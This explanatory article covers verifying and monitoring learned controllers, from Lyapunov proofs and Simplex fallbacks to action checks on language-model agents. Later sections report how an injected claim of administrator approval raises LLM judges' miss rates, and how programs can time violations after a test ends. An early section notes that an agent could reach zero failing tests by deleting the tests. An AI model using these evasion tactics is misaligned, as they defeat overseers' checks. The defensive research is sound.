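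A neural V doesn't always outperform a simpler one. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared several neural designs with a plain quadratic function, enlarging each verified region ring by ring until the check failed. For the pendulum, the best neural design averaged a region of 821, against 324 for the quadratic. For the path-following vehicle, the quadratic had the larger region, at 55.8 against 24.2, and its total running time was less than half as long.

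### Dynamics that are stable by construction

Researchers can also build the Lyapunov condition into a learned model of how a system moves, as Kolter and Manek did in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models* (2019). One network predicts the motion and another supplies V. Ledesma Martin and Pauli describe the method as projecting the predicted motion onto a half-space in which the system remains stable. This is the same kind of correction as the one that kept payments under the cap.

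Suppose V(x) = x², and the designer requires V to fall at a rate of at least 0.2·V. At x = 1, V changes at twice the velocity, so the velocity must be −0.1 or lower. The projection replaces a predicted velocity of 0.3 with −0.1 but leaves a prediction of −0.4 unchanged. The network that supplies V is convex in its inputs, like a bowl, so V has no second low point where the motion could get stuck.

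The guarantee applies to the model's predictions. This is useful for a stable object, such as a pendulum with friction, because small errors in an unconstrained model can build up until its predictions become absurd. If the object is unstable, the model will wrongly predict that it is stable. A controller can't use the same correction directly. A drone's motors, for example, produce forces and can't set its velocity at will, so in some states there may be no command that makes V fall.

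### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis usually covers a limited time and doesn't need a Lyapunov function. The program starts with a set of possible states, calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach after one step, and repeats the calculation from that new set. If none of the sets includes a forbidden state, the system is safe for the number of steps calculated.

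This can prove that a system is safe for a limited time, even where the Lyapunov argument failed. In the system with next x = 0.9x + u, where u may reach 0.2 times x, the size of x grows by at most a tenth per step. If x starts between −1 and 1, it is still within 2.9 of the target after 11 steps. If the limit is 3, the system is safe for those 11 steps, though it may be unstable in the long run. That could be enough for a manoeuvre with a definite end, such as parking. If one of the calculated sets fits inside the starting set, the result extends to all later steps, because the same calculation applies again.

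The weakness is that overestimates accumulate. Suppose the next x is x + u and the network always chooses u = −0.5x, so the range of x halves at every step. If x starts within ±1, u is within ±0.5, and a program that treats them as independent adds the two ranges and gets ±1.5. After ten steps, the true range is about ±0.001 and the calculated one is about ±58. Better methods track how u depends on x, as linear relaxation does inside a network.

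Shi and colleagues describe Lyapunov stability as a relatively strong guarantee because it ensures that the system converges to its target. Barrier functions and reachability analysis can show that a system avoids forbidden states without showing that it reaches its target.

### The model and the machine

All of these proofs concern equations, and the machine may not follow them. Suppose the true system in the first example is next x = 0.97x + u instead of 0.9x + u. With u up to 0.05 times x, x can grow by a factor of up to 1.02 at each step, and the proof no longer applies. The original proof would have worked for any coefficient of x below 0.95, so an engineer who knows the equations to within a certain error can include that error in the check.

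Some proofs are further removed from the machine because they rely on a learned model or on data instead of equations. In a benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues, a small ReLU network trained to approximate a quadrotor's motion replaces the equations, which makes the problem easier for verifiers to handle. A proof covers only that network, so someone still has to show how closely the network matches a real drone. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) derives a controller from data and verifies that it holds a simulated iron ball at a set height. This avoids writing the equations by hand, but the guarantee depends on whether the data describe the ball well enough.

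Outside disturbances weaken the guarantee a proof can give. If a disturbance persists, the system's error may stay bounded without shrinking to zero, as with the thermostat that a language model could adjust by up to 1 degree. Wei and colleagues train controllers for this weaker guarantee, in which the system ends up near its target and stays there. They tested the method on six simulated systems, including a robot arm. The 2024 work assumed no such disturbances, and MIT lists gusts of wind as a topic for future research.

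That work also left out sensor noise. The lidar drone started with only an estimate of its state, but its sensor readings were perfect. Every reading from a real lidar has a new error, so the estimate may never become exact.

Even without noise, the proof often omits a small area around the target. V falls by less and less as the system approaches the target, until the verifier can't distinguish the fall from zero. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore exclude this area and don't claim convergence to the target itself. Li and colleagues treat it more carefully, with conditions that ensure every trajectory enters a small inner region in finite time and never leaves it, which is enough for most practical purposes.

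Scaling these examples up to a working robot is harder. A grid with ten divisions per variable has 100 cells for two variables and a trillion for twelve. Verifiers split the space only where necessary, but the proof for the lidar drone still involved 2.7 billion subproblems. A humanoid robot can have dozens of state variables, and a camera adds thousands of inputs.

### Lyapunov claims about language-model agents

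It isn't clear what the terms in the proof would refer to for an agent built on a language model. The state has to include everything that affects the next step, such as the text in the prompt, the files the agent can edit and the websites it can change. The target has to be a state the system stays in once it gets there, but an agent that has finished a task usually stops or receives another one. There is also no agreed way to measure how far a half-finished task is from completion. Anyone who claims Lyapunov stability for a language model therefore has to define the state, the target and V, and then show that V falls from every state in a stated region. Recorded runs in which V fell aren't enough, because they are only a sample of the system's behavior.

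*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* defines stability more weakly than Lyapunov's condition does, since its definition allows an agent to make no progress and applies only on average. If an agent met this definition from every state, there would still be at most a one in ten chance that its remaining distance to the goal ever reached ten times the starting value. But proving that the agent meets it from every state would require knowing how the model responds in all of them.

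The harness can sometimes force a quantity to fall. Suppose a coding agent is working on a program with 12 failing tests. V is the number of failing tests, and the harness undoes any edit that doesn't reduce it. Every edit the harness keeps then lowers V, however bad the model is, so it keeps at most 12. But the model may never find the next acceptable edit, so V can get stuck above 0. The rule also blocks any repair that has to break one test before it fixes two others. And V = 0 doesn't mean that the program is correct, since the agent could get there by deleting the tests.

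## Monitors that hand control to a trusted fallback

Proofs about learned controllers quickly come to take a lot of computation, as with the 2.7 billion subproblems for the lidar drone. The Simplex architecture avoids the need for such proofs by pairing the learned controller with a fallback controller simple enough to verify. A decision module hands control to the fallback before the system leaves its limits. Developers can then retrain or replace the learned controller without repeating the safety proof.

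Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the idea in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, summarises it as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback only has to maintain or restore safety. For example, a delivery drone could have a learned controller that plans routes through gusty streets and a fallback that can only hover and land.

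The trusted code consists of the fallback, the decision module and whatever they run on. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee holds only if the fallback and the decision module both run correctly in every control cycle. An operating-system fault that crashes either one therefore ends the guarantee, even if their own code has no errors.

### Switching while the fallback can still recover

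Suppose a learned controller is driving a car towards a wall, and the fallback can brake at 5 metres per second squared. From a speed of v metres per second, the car needs v²/10 metres to stop, which is 40 metres at 20 metres per second. If the decision module switches to the fallback at that speed only 10 metres from the wall, the car will crash, even though it is still within its limits at the moment of the switch.

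*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on these methods, therefore distinguishes states that satisfy the limits now from states where a controller can keep satisfying them. The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. For the car, these are all the states in which the distance to the wall is more than v²/10.

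The decision module has to switch slightly before the car reaches the edge of the recoverable set, because it checks the state only at intervals. If it checks every tenth of a second and the learned controller can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, then before the next check the car could travel another 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second. It would then need 41.2 metres to stop, so the module has to switch at 43.2 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general method, which shrinks the recoverable set by a margin based on the time between checks and the fastest rate at which the state can change.

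Engineers can calculate a recoverable set in advance from a Lyapunov function V for the fallback. Once the system is in a suitable region where V is below a fixed value, the fallback keeps it there. For complicated systems, though, the calculated set is often much smaller than the full recoverable set, so the fallback takes over when it doesn't need to.

Alternatively, at every check, the decision module can simulate the fallback from the current state and confirm that the path stays within the limits and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as a standstill. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its path might end in a circle at a safe height. This method works better in changing surroundings, but the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs. The simulation also takes computing time during operation, which *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions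 of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives as a reason to prefer simpler switching rules on small computers.

The module also needs a rule for handing control back. If it does so as soon as the system is clear of the boundary, the learned controller may steer straight back toward it, causing control to alternate rapidly between the two controllers. This switching, called chattering, can wear out motors and valves. A latched system avoids it by keeping the fallback in control until a separate condition holds, such as a fixed delay or a person's approval, but the system then spends longer under the less capable controller.

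### A rescue over Arizona

US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried a monitor of this kind since 2014, with a human pilot as the unverified controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

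The fallback on the F-16 is that single manoeuvre. The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow during it and compares that path with a stored terrain map, plus a buffer. Conditions here favour a monitor because the ground doesn't move and is already mapped.

False alarms were a major concern. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". In a 1995 study of what pilots would accept, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic pull-up wouldn't be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could succeed.

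Hobbs and colleagues give the system's reliability as 98 per cent. If that means one recovery in 50 fails, the system can meet the aviation target of one catastrophe in a billion hours only if the aircraft needs rescuing at most once in 20 million hours. That may be reasonable to expect of trained pilots, but a learned controller could need rescuing far more often. The controller therefore has to be fairly good before a fallback is added, because the fallback can't make up for a bad one.

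### Shields for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, with rewards for good results, so the controller can do damage while it is learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced a program called a shield that blocks unsafe actions during and after training. An algorithm builds the shield from a specification and a simplified model of how the environment can respond.

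One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and users draw off up to 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Nobody knows exactly how the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level, so the controller has to learn when to open the valve to save energy. The abstract model leaves out the heater because the safety rules don't depend on it.

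The algorithm treats the problem as a game between the system, which sets the valve, and the environment, which chooses any flow within the stated ranges. The system loses if it ever breaks a rule. The algorithm first marks the states where a rule is already broken, then marks every state from which the environment can force the game into a marked state. It repeats the second step until there are no new states to mark. The system can stay safe forever from any state left unmarked, and the shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to lead to one of these states.

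If the valve opens at 94 litres, up to 6 litres could flow in before it is allowed to close, and the tank would be full. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. It also keeps an open valve from closing until the level reaches 4 litres, because users could draw off 3 litres before the valve is allowed to open again. The full game has 602 states, and the shield took less than a second to compute.

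The shielded learners performed at least as well as the unshielded ones in every test. A simulated car with a shield never hit a wall while learning to drive around a block, but the same learner without a shield was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded car and tank controllers also learned faster than the unshielded ones. In the video game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations without changing the learner's performance.

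How much a shield helped could depend on how the learner used it. In one test, a robot shared a grid with a moving opponent. The robot found the best path only when it gave the shield three actions ranked by preference and wasn't penalized for the ones the shield rejected. It learned a worse path if it proposed a single action or received penalties, and it also missed the best path without a shield. All of these tests took place in simulation, and in the grids the abstract model was exact.

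A shield has to stay in place after training. If the learner received the reward for whatever action the shield substituted, training did not discourage it from proposing unsafe ones.

The guarantee also depends on the abstract model being accurate. If a new pump delivers 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 could bring the level to 102. The method does not protect against this, because the game counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the system. Once the shield detects such behaviour, it allows every action, so a cautious designer would add an alarm or a shutdown at that point.

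### Probabilistic shields

An ordinary shield is designed for the worst case, however unlikely. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) credits Jansen and colleagues with extending shields in 2020 to environments that behave randomly. A probabilistic shield estimates how likely each action is to lead to a violation and blocks those that are too risky.

Suppose that each second the valve is open, the tank's level has a 10 per cent chance of rising by 2 litres and otherwise rises by 1 litre. If the valve opens at 94 litres, the tank fills only if the level rises by 2 litres three times in a row, which has a probability of 0.001. If it opens at 95 litres, two such rises out of three are enough, and the probability is 0.028. A shield with a risk limit of 1 per cent would allow the valve to open at 94 litres but not at 95.

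The system can operate over a slightly wider range, but overflow is no longer ruled out. If the valve opens at 94 a thousand times, the chance of at least one overflow is 63 per cent. The designer also has to know the probabilities, which are harder to establish than the ranges. For an ordinary shield, the designer needs to know only that the inflow never exceeds 2 litres per second, while a probabilistic one depends on how often the inflow reaches that rate.

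### Control barrier functions

Many controllers output a number, such as a force or a flow rate, so the monitor can adjust a proposal instead of rejecting it. A control barrier function measures how much room the system has left. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and the filter allows an action only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(current state)

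where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The system can approach the limit, but it has to slow down as it gets closer.

For a tank with a limit of 10, h can be the remaining margin, 10 minus the level. With γ = ½, the margin can shrink by at most half in each step. If the level is 9, the margin is 1 and must still be at least 0.5 after the next step. If a learned controller proposes a rise of 2, which would take the level to 11, the filter cuts the rise to 0.5. It would leave a proposed rise of 0.3 unchanged. After the rise of 0.5, the level is 9.5 and the largest rise permitted in the next step is 0.25.

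The filter slows filling. An unfiltered pump that adds 2 units per step fills an empty tank to 10 in five steps, whereas with the filter the level takes nine steps to get within 0.1 of the limit and never quite reaches it. Setting γ to 0.9 would speed this up, but a pump that delivered 20 per cent more than the command would then overfill the tank from 9, because the permitted rise of 0.9 would become 1.08. With γ = ½, the same pump would raise the level by only 0.6.

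In continuous time, the condition limits how fast h can fall, and for many machines it is a linear inequality in the command. The filter then chooses the permitted command closest to the proposed one. If there is only one such inequality, the half-space formula that kept payments under the cap also gives this command, except that the boundary now depends on the machine's state.

The hard part is choosing h. For the car, distance minus stopping distance, d − v²/10, works because it is positive only when the car can still stop before the wall. Distance alone fails because it is still positive at 10 metres from the wall and 20 metres per second, when the car can no longer stop in time. A barrier function therefore requires much the same knowledge of the machine as a Simplex switch does.

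Hobbs and colleagues write that these filters eliminate chattering because they change the command smoothly. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* lists chattering among the drawbacks of safety filters. Both may be right, since the command can change smoothly when calculated exactly but still jump when readings near the boundary are noisy.

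Making the smallest correction at each step can also produce a poor result overall. A robot heading straight for a pillar may slow down and stop in front of it, when an early turn would have taken it past. Min and Azizan's HardNet layer also corrects commands one at a time, and it made their simulated vehicle's routes score worse on the cost function.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

The standards organisation ASTM sets out a general design for such monitors in F3269. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) is the current edition. The standards committee wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft with functions that nobody can certify by the usual methods, including functions based on machine learning. It requires four components around the unverified function:

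| Component | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Screens data from unverified sources, checks all data for consistency, and reports their accuracy and delay |
| Safety monitor | Detects behaviour that will take the aircraft out of its safe state, and selects a recovery function in time |
| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source at all times |
| Recovery function | Is available when selected, uses only checked data, and keeps the aircraft within its bounds |

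The designer must also work out the system's coverage, the set of conditions where at least one monitor can detect trouble and at least one recovery function can deal with it. If the monitor works in any weather but the fallback can handle only light winds, coverage is limited to light winds, and the aircraft may rely on the system only in those conditions. The designer also has to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, prevent harmful jolts during switching, and provide for component failures.

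The standard only recommends that the designer set an acceptable rate of false alarms, prevent chattering and avoid using the monitor to make up for a poorly designed function. It leaves the required level of assurance to a separate safety assessment, so one can't tell from a claim of compliance how often the system may fail. ASTM also notes that when the committee wrote the standard, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such functions.

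### When the model is wrong

If the road in front of the wall is wet and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the decision module switches too late at 43.2 metres. In the worst case, the car hits the wall at about 13 metres per second, even though every part of the software has worked as designed.

The usual remedy is a robust margin: the designer calculates the recoverable set for the worst conditions they expect. For braking as weak as this, the module has to switch at 71 metres. Unless it can measure the grip, it will also switch at that distance on dry roads, which leaves the learned controller less room even when there is no danger.

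Damage can change a machine more than its designer allowed for. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the system moves, and that the original Simplex design may then stop working. They propose a version intended to handle software and physical failures at the same time.

Delay, like weak brakes, increases the switching distance. If the car took half a second to respond instead of a tenth, the distance on a dry road would grow from 43 to 57 metres. The time the fallback takes also matters. According to *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026), existing methods for designing fallbacks don't consider a deadline for correcting an unsafe course. A proof that the fallback will eventually return a system to its target is of little use if the system has to be back within two seconds.

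### When the monitor and the controller share a sensor

A monitor can only compare the state it receives with the limits. If the monitor and the learned controller rely on the same neural network to read the camera image, and the network misses a pedestrian, the monitor will calculate that the road is clear. It won't activate the fallback, even if the fallback could stop the car in time.

The input manager in ASTM's design addresses part of this problem. It can reject a compass reading of 400 degrees or a position that jumps further than the aircraft could have flown, and it can combine readings from several sensors. But an empty road is a plausible input, so a range check won't detect that the pedestrian is missing.

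An independent sensor, such as radar, is a better answer. If each sensor misses an obstacle once in 1,000 times and the misses are unrelated, both will miss it once in a million. But if a tenth of each sensor's misses come from fog that affects both, they will miss together about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times as often. Braking whenever either sensor reports an obstacle also means braking for the false alarms of both.

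A bad reading can make the fallback dangerous. A faulty navigation unit could cause Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore must stay off when a component it depends on fails, which leaves the pilot without its protection.

### When there is no safe fallback

Stopping is a good fallback for a warehouse robot, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger. The right fallback can also change during a journey. Auto GCAS must not activate while the aircraft is refuelling in the air or landing, when it has to approach the ground.

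Sometimes nobody can prove in advance that a capable fallback is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that runtime checks can replace that proof. For example, the decision module might store a plan that it has checked and that ends in a safe state. It carries out a new action only if the fallback can supply another such plan to follow that action. Otherwise, it continues with the stored plan. The fallback can then be a neural network, because a bad plan fails the check and never takes effect. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, although they occasionally issued unsafe commands.

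The method still has to start from a safe plan, and its checks are only as accurate as the model they use. A stored plan may also become unsafe if something unexpected enters its path. These problems are easier to avoid with a group of aircraft whose positions and movements are available to the module than on a city street.

Actions that take effect at once are harder to fit into this scheme. A car passes through many states on its way to a wall, and the fallback can take over in any of them. Sending an email or a bank transfer has no intermediate states, so a monitor that waits for signs of trouble acts too late. The monitor has to check each action before the system takes it, and Ray uses this approach in his analysis of software agents that use language models. He also notes that shields assume a finite model, or one with known probabilities, and conditions that a program can evaluate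 exactly. A program can check exactly whether a payment exceeds a cap, but deciding whether an email contains personal data takes a classifier that is sometimes wrong.

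## Which rules a runtime check can enforce

A runtime check can be based on what a program has done and is about to do, but not on what it will do later. Because of this limit, a monitor that tracks a program's steps and stops it when the next one would break a rule can enforce only safety properties, as Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies*.

### Monitors that can only stop a program

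A runtime monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations each show at a definite step and can't be put right later. Violations must show at a definite step because the monitor has to act after a finite number of steps. The monitor also can't wait for a later step to put a violation right, because the program might halt first and leave the rule broken. It has to reject what the program has done so far, whatever might have followed.

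Schneider describes these monitors as security automata, which have a set of states. Each state has a list of the steps it accepts and the state each step leads to. Two states are enough to stop a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The first accepts every step, and reading a file moves the automaton to the second, which accepts everything except sending. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor stops it. This works only if the definition of "send" covers every way of getting a message out, and Schneider warns that some of these may be buried deep in the system.

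A monitor can't enforce a rule that depends on more than one run. For example, whether a published report reveals a secret depends on what the program would have published if the secret had been different.

There are also safety properties that a monitor can't enforce. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property because a clock will show any violation, but a monitor can't prevent the violation by stopping the program, since time keeps passing. If the limit were ten program steps, the monitor could enforce it by stopping the program after the tenth. A monitor also can't make the purchasing program buy its ticket within an hour.

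### Holding back and inserting actions

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies more powerful monitors. An edit automaton can stop a program, hold back one of its actions or insert an action of its own. The resulting actions must always obey the rule (soundness), and a run that already obeys the rule must keep its meaning (transparency).

One example is a San Francisco cable car, where passengers must show a ticket either before or after boarding. Suppose someone tries to board without having shown one. A monitor that can only stop actions may let on a passenger who never shows a ticket, or block one who was about to show it. A monitor that can insert actions adds a showing of the ticket before the boarding. The passenger can still show the ticket later, because showing it twice has the same effect as showing it once.

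The extra power depends on such equivalences. Ligatti and colleagues also consider a stricter standard, under which the monitor must pass each action of a compliant program unchanged before looking at the next. They prove that unless the designer knows in advance that the program can't produce certain sequences, holding back and inserting actions then add nothing, and the monitor can again enforce only safety properties.

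They consider the stricter standard appropriate for interactive programs, which need the result of one action before continuing. Most language-model agents work this way. For example, an agent booking a trip can't choose a flight until its search has returned some.

### Three rules for a payments assistant

Ray studies which rules an action check can enforce. An action check is code that allows, blocks or replaces an agent's proposed action before it takes effect. Schneider's monitor ends the run at the first attempted violation, whereas an agent usually carries on after a block and proposes something else. Ray's example is an assistant that can send emails and transfer money under three rules:

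- never transfer more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day
- send nothing more after the user has withdrawn access
- never email personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list

A runtime check can decide the first two rules exactly from the record of past actions. The cap works like the purchasing program's, except that the check keeps a separate total for each recipient on each day and takes the date from a trusted clock. The assistant could still send the full amount to each of fifty recipients, so a limit on total spending needs another counter. For the second rule, the check only needs to record whether the user has withdrawn access.

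The third rule is different because only part of it can be checked exactly. Looking up the recipient on the list is exact, but deciding whether the text contains personal data takes a classifier or language model, which makes some errors.

Ray's characterisation theorem covers the case where every query the check makes returns an exact answer. In that case, the check can enforce a rule without ever interfering with a compliant agent if and only if the rule is a safety property and the check can determine from the record whether the next action would break the rule.

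If both conditions hold, the check blocks the actions that would break the rule. The rule must be a safety property because otherwise some endless sequence of actions breaks it, even though the agent could still have complied after any finite part of the sequence. The check has to allow each action because the agent may still comply, so it allows the whole sequence.

"Every payment is eventually confirmed" is a rule of this kind. When the assistant proposes a payment, the check has to allow it because a confirmation may follow. If none does, the money has already been sent. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived and then release both. Ray's check can't, because it has to decide on each action immediately. That constraint is as much an obstacle as the payment being irreversible. A designer who is free to change the rule can turn it into a safety property by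 requiring confirmation before payment.

### Misses and false blocks

A fallible judge typically gives each proposal a risk score, and the check blocks any proposal that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses (violations that get through) but increases false blocks (compliant actions the check stops).

Ray tested his formulas on a simulated judge whose scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Compliant actions score 0 on average and violations 2.5. The trade-off for this judge is steep:

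| Violations missed | Compliant actions blocked |
|---|---|
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 72% |

No other way of using the same scores can improve on these figures. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, which gives the lowest possible rate of false blocks for any chosen miss rate. A second judge can help only if it supplies new information.

Even a low miss rate adds up over a long task. If the judge misses 1 per cent of violations and an agent makes 50 violating proposals, the chance that at least one gets through is

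1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.395

or about 39 per cent, if the misses are independent. To bring this down to 5 per cent, the judge could miss only about 0.1 per cent of violations, and the simulated judge would then block 72 per cent of compliant actions. The risk is much lower if the agent seldom tries to break the rule. If each of the 50 proposals has a one in ten chance of being a violation, a miss rate of 1 per cent gives a total risk of 4.9 per cent.

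The misses are probably not independent, because a judge that misses one violation will often miss similar ones. Without assuming independence, the chance of at least one miss in 50 violating proposals could be from 1 to 50 per cent. That range also assumes a miss rate of 1 per cent, which will rise if an attacker finds out what wording the judge accepts.

### Calibrating a judge

Conformal calibration sets the threshold so that the miss rate has a guaranteed limit. The designer collects examples of violations and has the judge score them. With 99 examples and a limit of 5 per cent, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If the next violation is drawn in the same way as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest five places, so the chance of a miss is at most 5 per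 cent.

This works for any judge, but a poor one needs a very low threshold. With fewer than 19 examples, the only threshold that guarantees the 5 per cent limit is one that blocks everything. To keep to that limit over a 50-step task, the designer can divide it by 50, but then needs at least 999 examples. Calibrating on whole recorded tasks avoids the division, provided future tasks resemble the recorded ones.

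Ray tried calibration on 23 judges, using 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents that use tools. Of these, 97 were legitimate user requests and 35 were violations, meaning instructions an attacker might plant. With a limit of 5 per cent, every judge blocked everything, because only half of the violations were used for calibration, and that was too few. With a limit of 10 per cent, the judge based on Gemma-2-9B missed 1 per cent of the violations and blocked 78 per cent of the legitimate requests.

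Judges may do better in use than they did here, because they saw each instruction without the conversation around it. In a separate test, Ray gave three judges 123 pairs of identical actions with their context. Within each pair, the only difference was whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted text returned by a tool. A judge with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version riskier in 116 pairs. One with 3 billion parameters did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the other 108.

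The guarantee also fails if an attacker changes what the judge sees. Ray added a short note to each violation claiming that an administrator had already approved it. At a fixed threshold, the note raised the miss rate of eight of the 11 judges he tested by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B's miss rate rose from 23 to 80 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 29 to 14 per cent, but with only 35 violations, that could be chance.

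If a designer knew how much the strongest possible attack could raise the miss rate, they could restore the guarantee by calibrating to a stricter limit. But an experiment with one attack measures only that attack's effect, and a stronger attack may raise the miss rate further.

### How blocking changes what the agent does next

Testing a judge on recorded actions can't show how an agent will respond to being blocked. Ray describes two systems that behave identically until they are blocked, when one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. No one can tell them apart using data recorded without the check, however much there is, yet the second needs much more blocking to keep it safe.

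A check can block fewer compliant proposals at the same risk limit if it records what it has already blocked. In a two-step model that Ray works out exactly, the proposal after a block always gets the same score, whether the blocked one scored high or low. But it is a violation 60 per cent of the time after a high score and 2 per cent of the time after a low one. With the risk limited to 5 per cent, a check that records the first score blocks an average of 0.55 compliant proposals per run, compared with 1.14 for a check with a fixed threshold.

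Ray also ran a small agent, based on the 2024 model Qwen2.5-7B, through 949 AgentDojo tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions. He compared its results with no check and with two different judges:

| Judge | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

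The smaller judge stopped most of the attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. On the 560 office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a check, it blocked 85 per cent of calls and cut the completion rate from 26 to 16 per cent. The drop from 45 to 30 attacks with the larger judge could be chance. The two judges also used different thresholds, so the table doesn't show that a smaller judge is safer.

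Some attacks succeeded only when a judge was present. Ray reran the 389 tasks from the three groups where attacks could work and compared the outcomes task by task. The smaller judge prevented 34 attacks, but another 5 succeeded only with it in place. The larger judge prevented 29, but another 22 succeeded only with it in place. According to Ray, a block can send the agent down a path that leads to a different attack. Part of the effect may be random variation, because without any check, 45 attacks on these tasks succeeded in the first run and 38 in the second.

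### Judging a whole program in advance

Agents also write programs, and an operator may want to approve a program before running any of it. Rice's theorem limits what that approval can guarantee about the program's behavior, as opposed to its text. If some programs have a behavioral property and others don't, no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether the program has that property.

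Suppose a checker could always tell correctly whether a program will ever perform a forbidden action. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, performs the forbidden action if the answer is "safe", and does nothing if the answer is "unsafe". Either answer would be wrong, so no such checker can exist.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that a gatekeeper with a finite rulebook cannot certify all the safe programs without also certifying an unsafe one. Certifying all the safe programs and no unsafe ones is a weaker requirement than giving a correct answer every time. The gatekeeper can read the code and search for as long as it likes, but it may approve a program only if it finds evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The programs can perform any computation, with no limit on time or memory,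 and the rules concern only what the programs visibly do.

The proof uses programs that run some computation and perform the forbidden action if it finishes. Such a program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. A rulebook that certified every safe program would therefore provide evidence, for every computation that never finishes, that it never finishes. Anyone could then find out whether a computation finishes by running it and searching for that evidence at the same time, since either the computation will finish or the search will find the evidence. Alan Turing proved that no method can do this for every computation.

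One of Pérez-Acle's example programs checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is short and easy to read, but it is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which no one has proved or disproved.

Unsafe programs are easier to identify, because running one long enough will expose it. Two other rules have no complete rulebook for either the programs that comply or those that don't. The first rule requires a program's output to be the same whichever of two secrets it receives. Two outputs that match so far may differ later, and if one falls behind, an observer can't tell whether that program has stopped or is just slow. The second rule requires a program to eventually answer every request.

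Pérez-Acle acknowledges that most of the ingredients are classical. His additions include a measure of how simple the missed programs can be. If a sound rulebook's checking code is n bits long, there is a safe program only slightly longer than n bits that the rulebook can't certify. The program searches for its own certificate and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't contain that certificate, so the program searches forever and never performs the action.

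A time limit makes the question answerable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until the limit. But a checker that is always right has to run for roughly the whole time limit on some programs, because a program can again run the checker on itself and do the opposite of the checker's prediction.

These results describe the worst case. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Running each program for eight steps missed 30 per cent of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest tested. Running each for 128 steps missed none at any length. Ordinary programs rarely run for long before a violation appears, but someone who knows how long the test lasts can write a program that breaks the rules only after the test ends.

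An action check can still enforce a spending cap, because it only has to evaluate the next payment. An operator can check an agent's script the same way, by intercepting each operation as the script runs. But this may reveal a violation only after the script has already moved some files or sent some of its emails.

The same kind of limit can apply to the rules themselves. A rule that can never block anything is probably a mistake, so its writer may want to check for this. Ray proves that no program can do this check for every rule if rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, because two such counters are enough to simulate any computer. A program can check every rule if counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. Such rules are enough for caps, quotas and withdrawal of access.

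### Rejecting some safe programs

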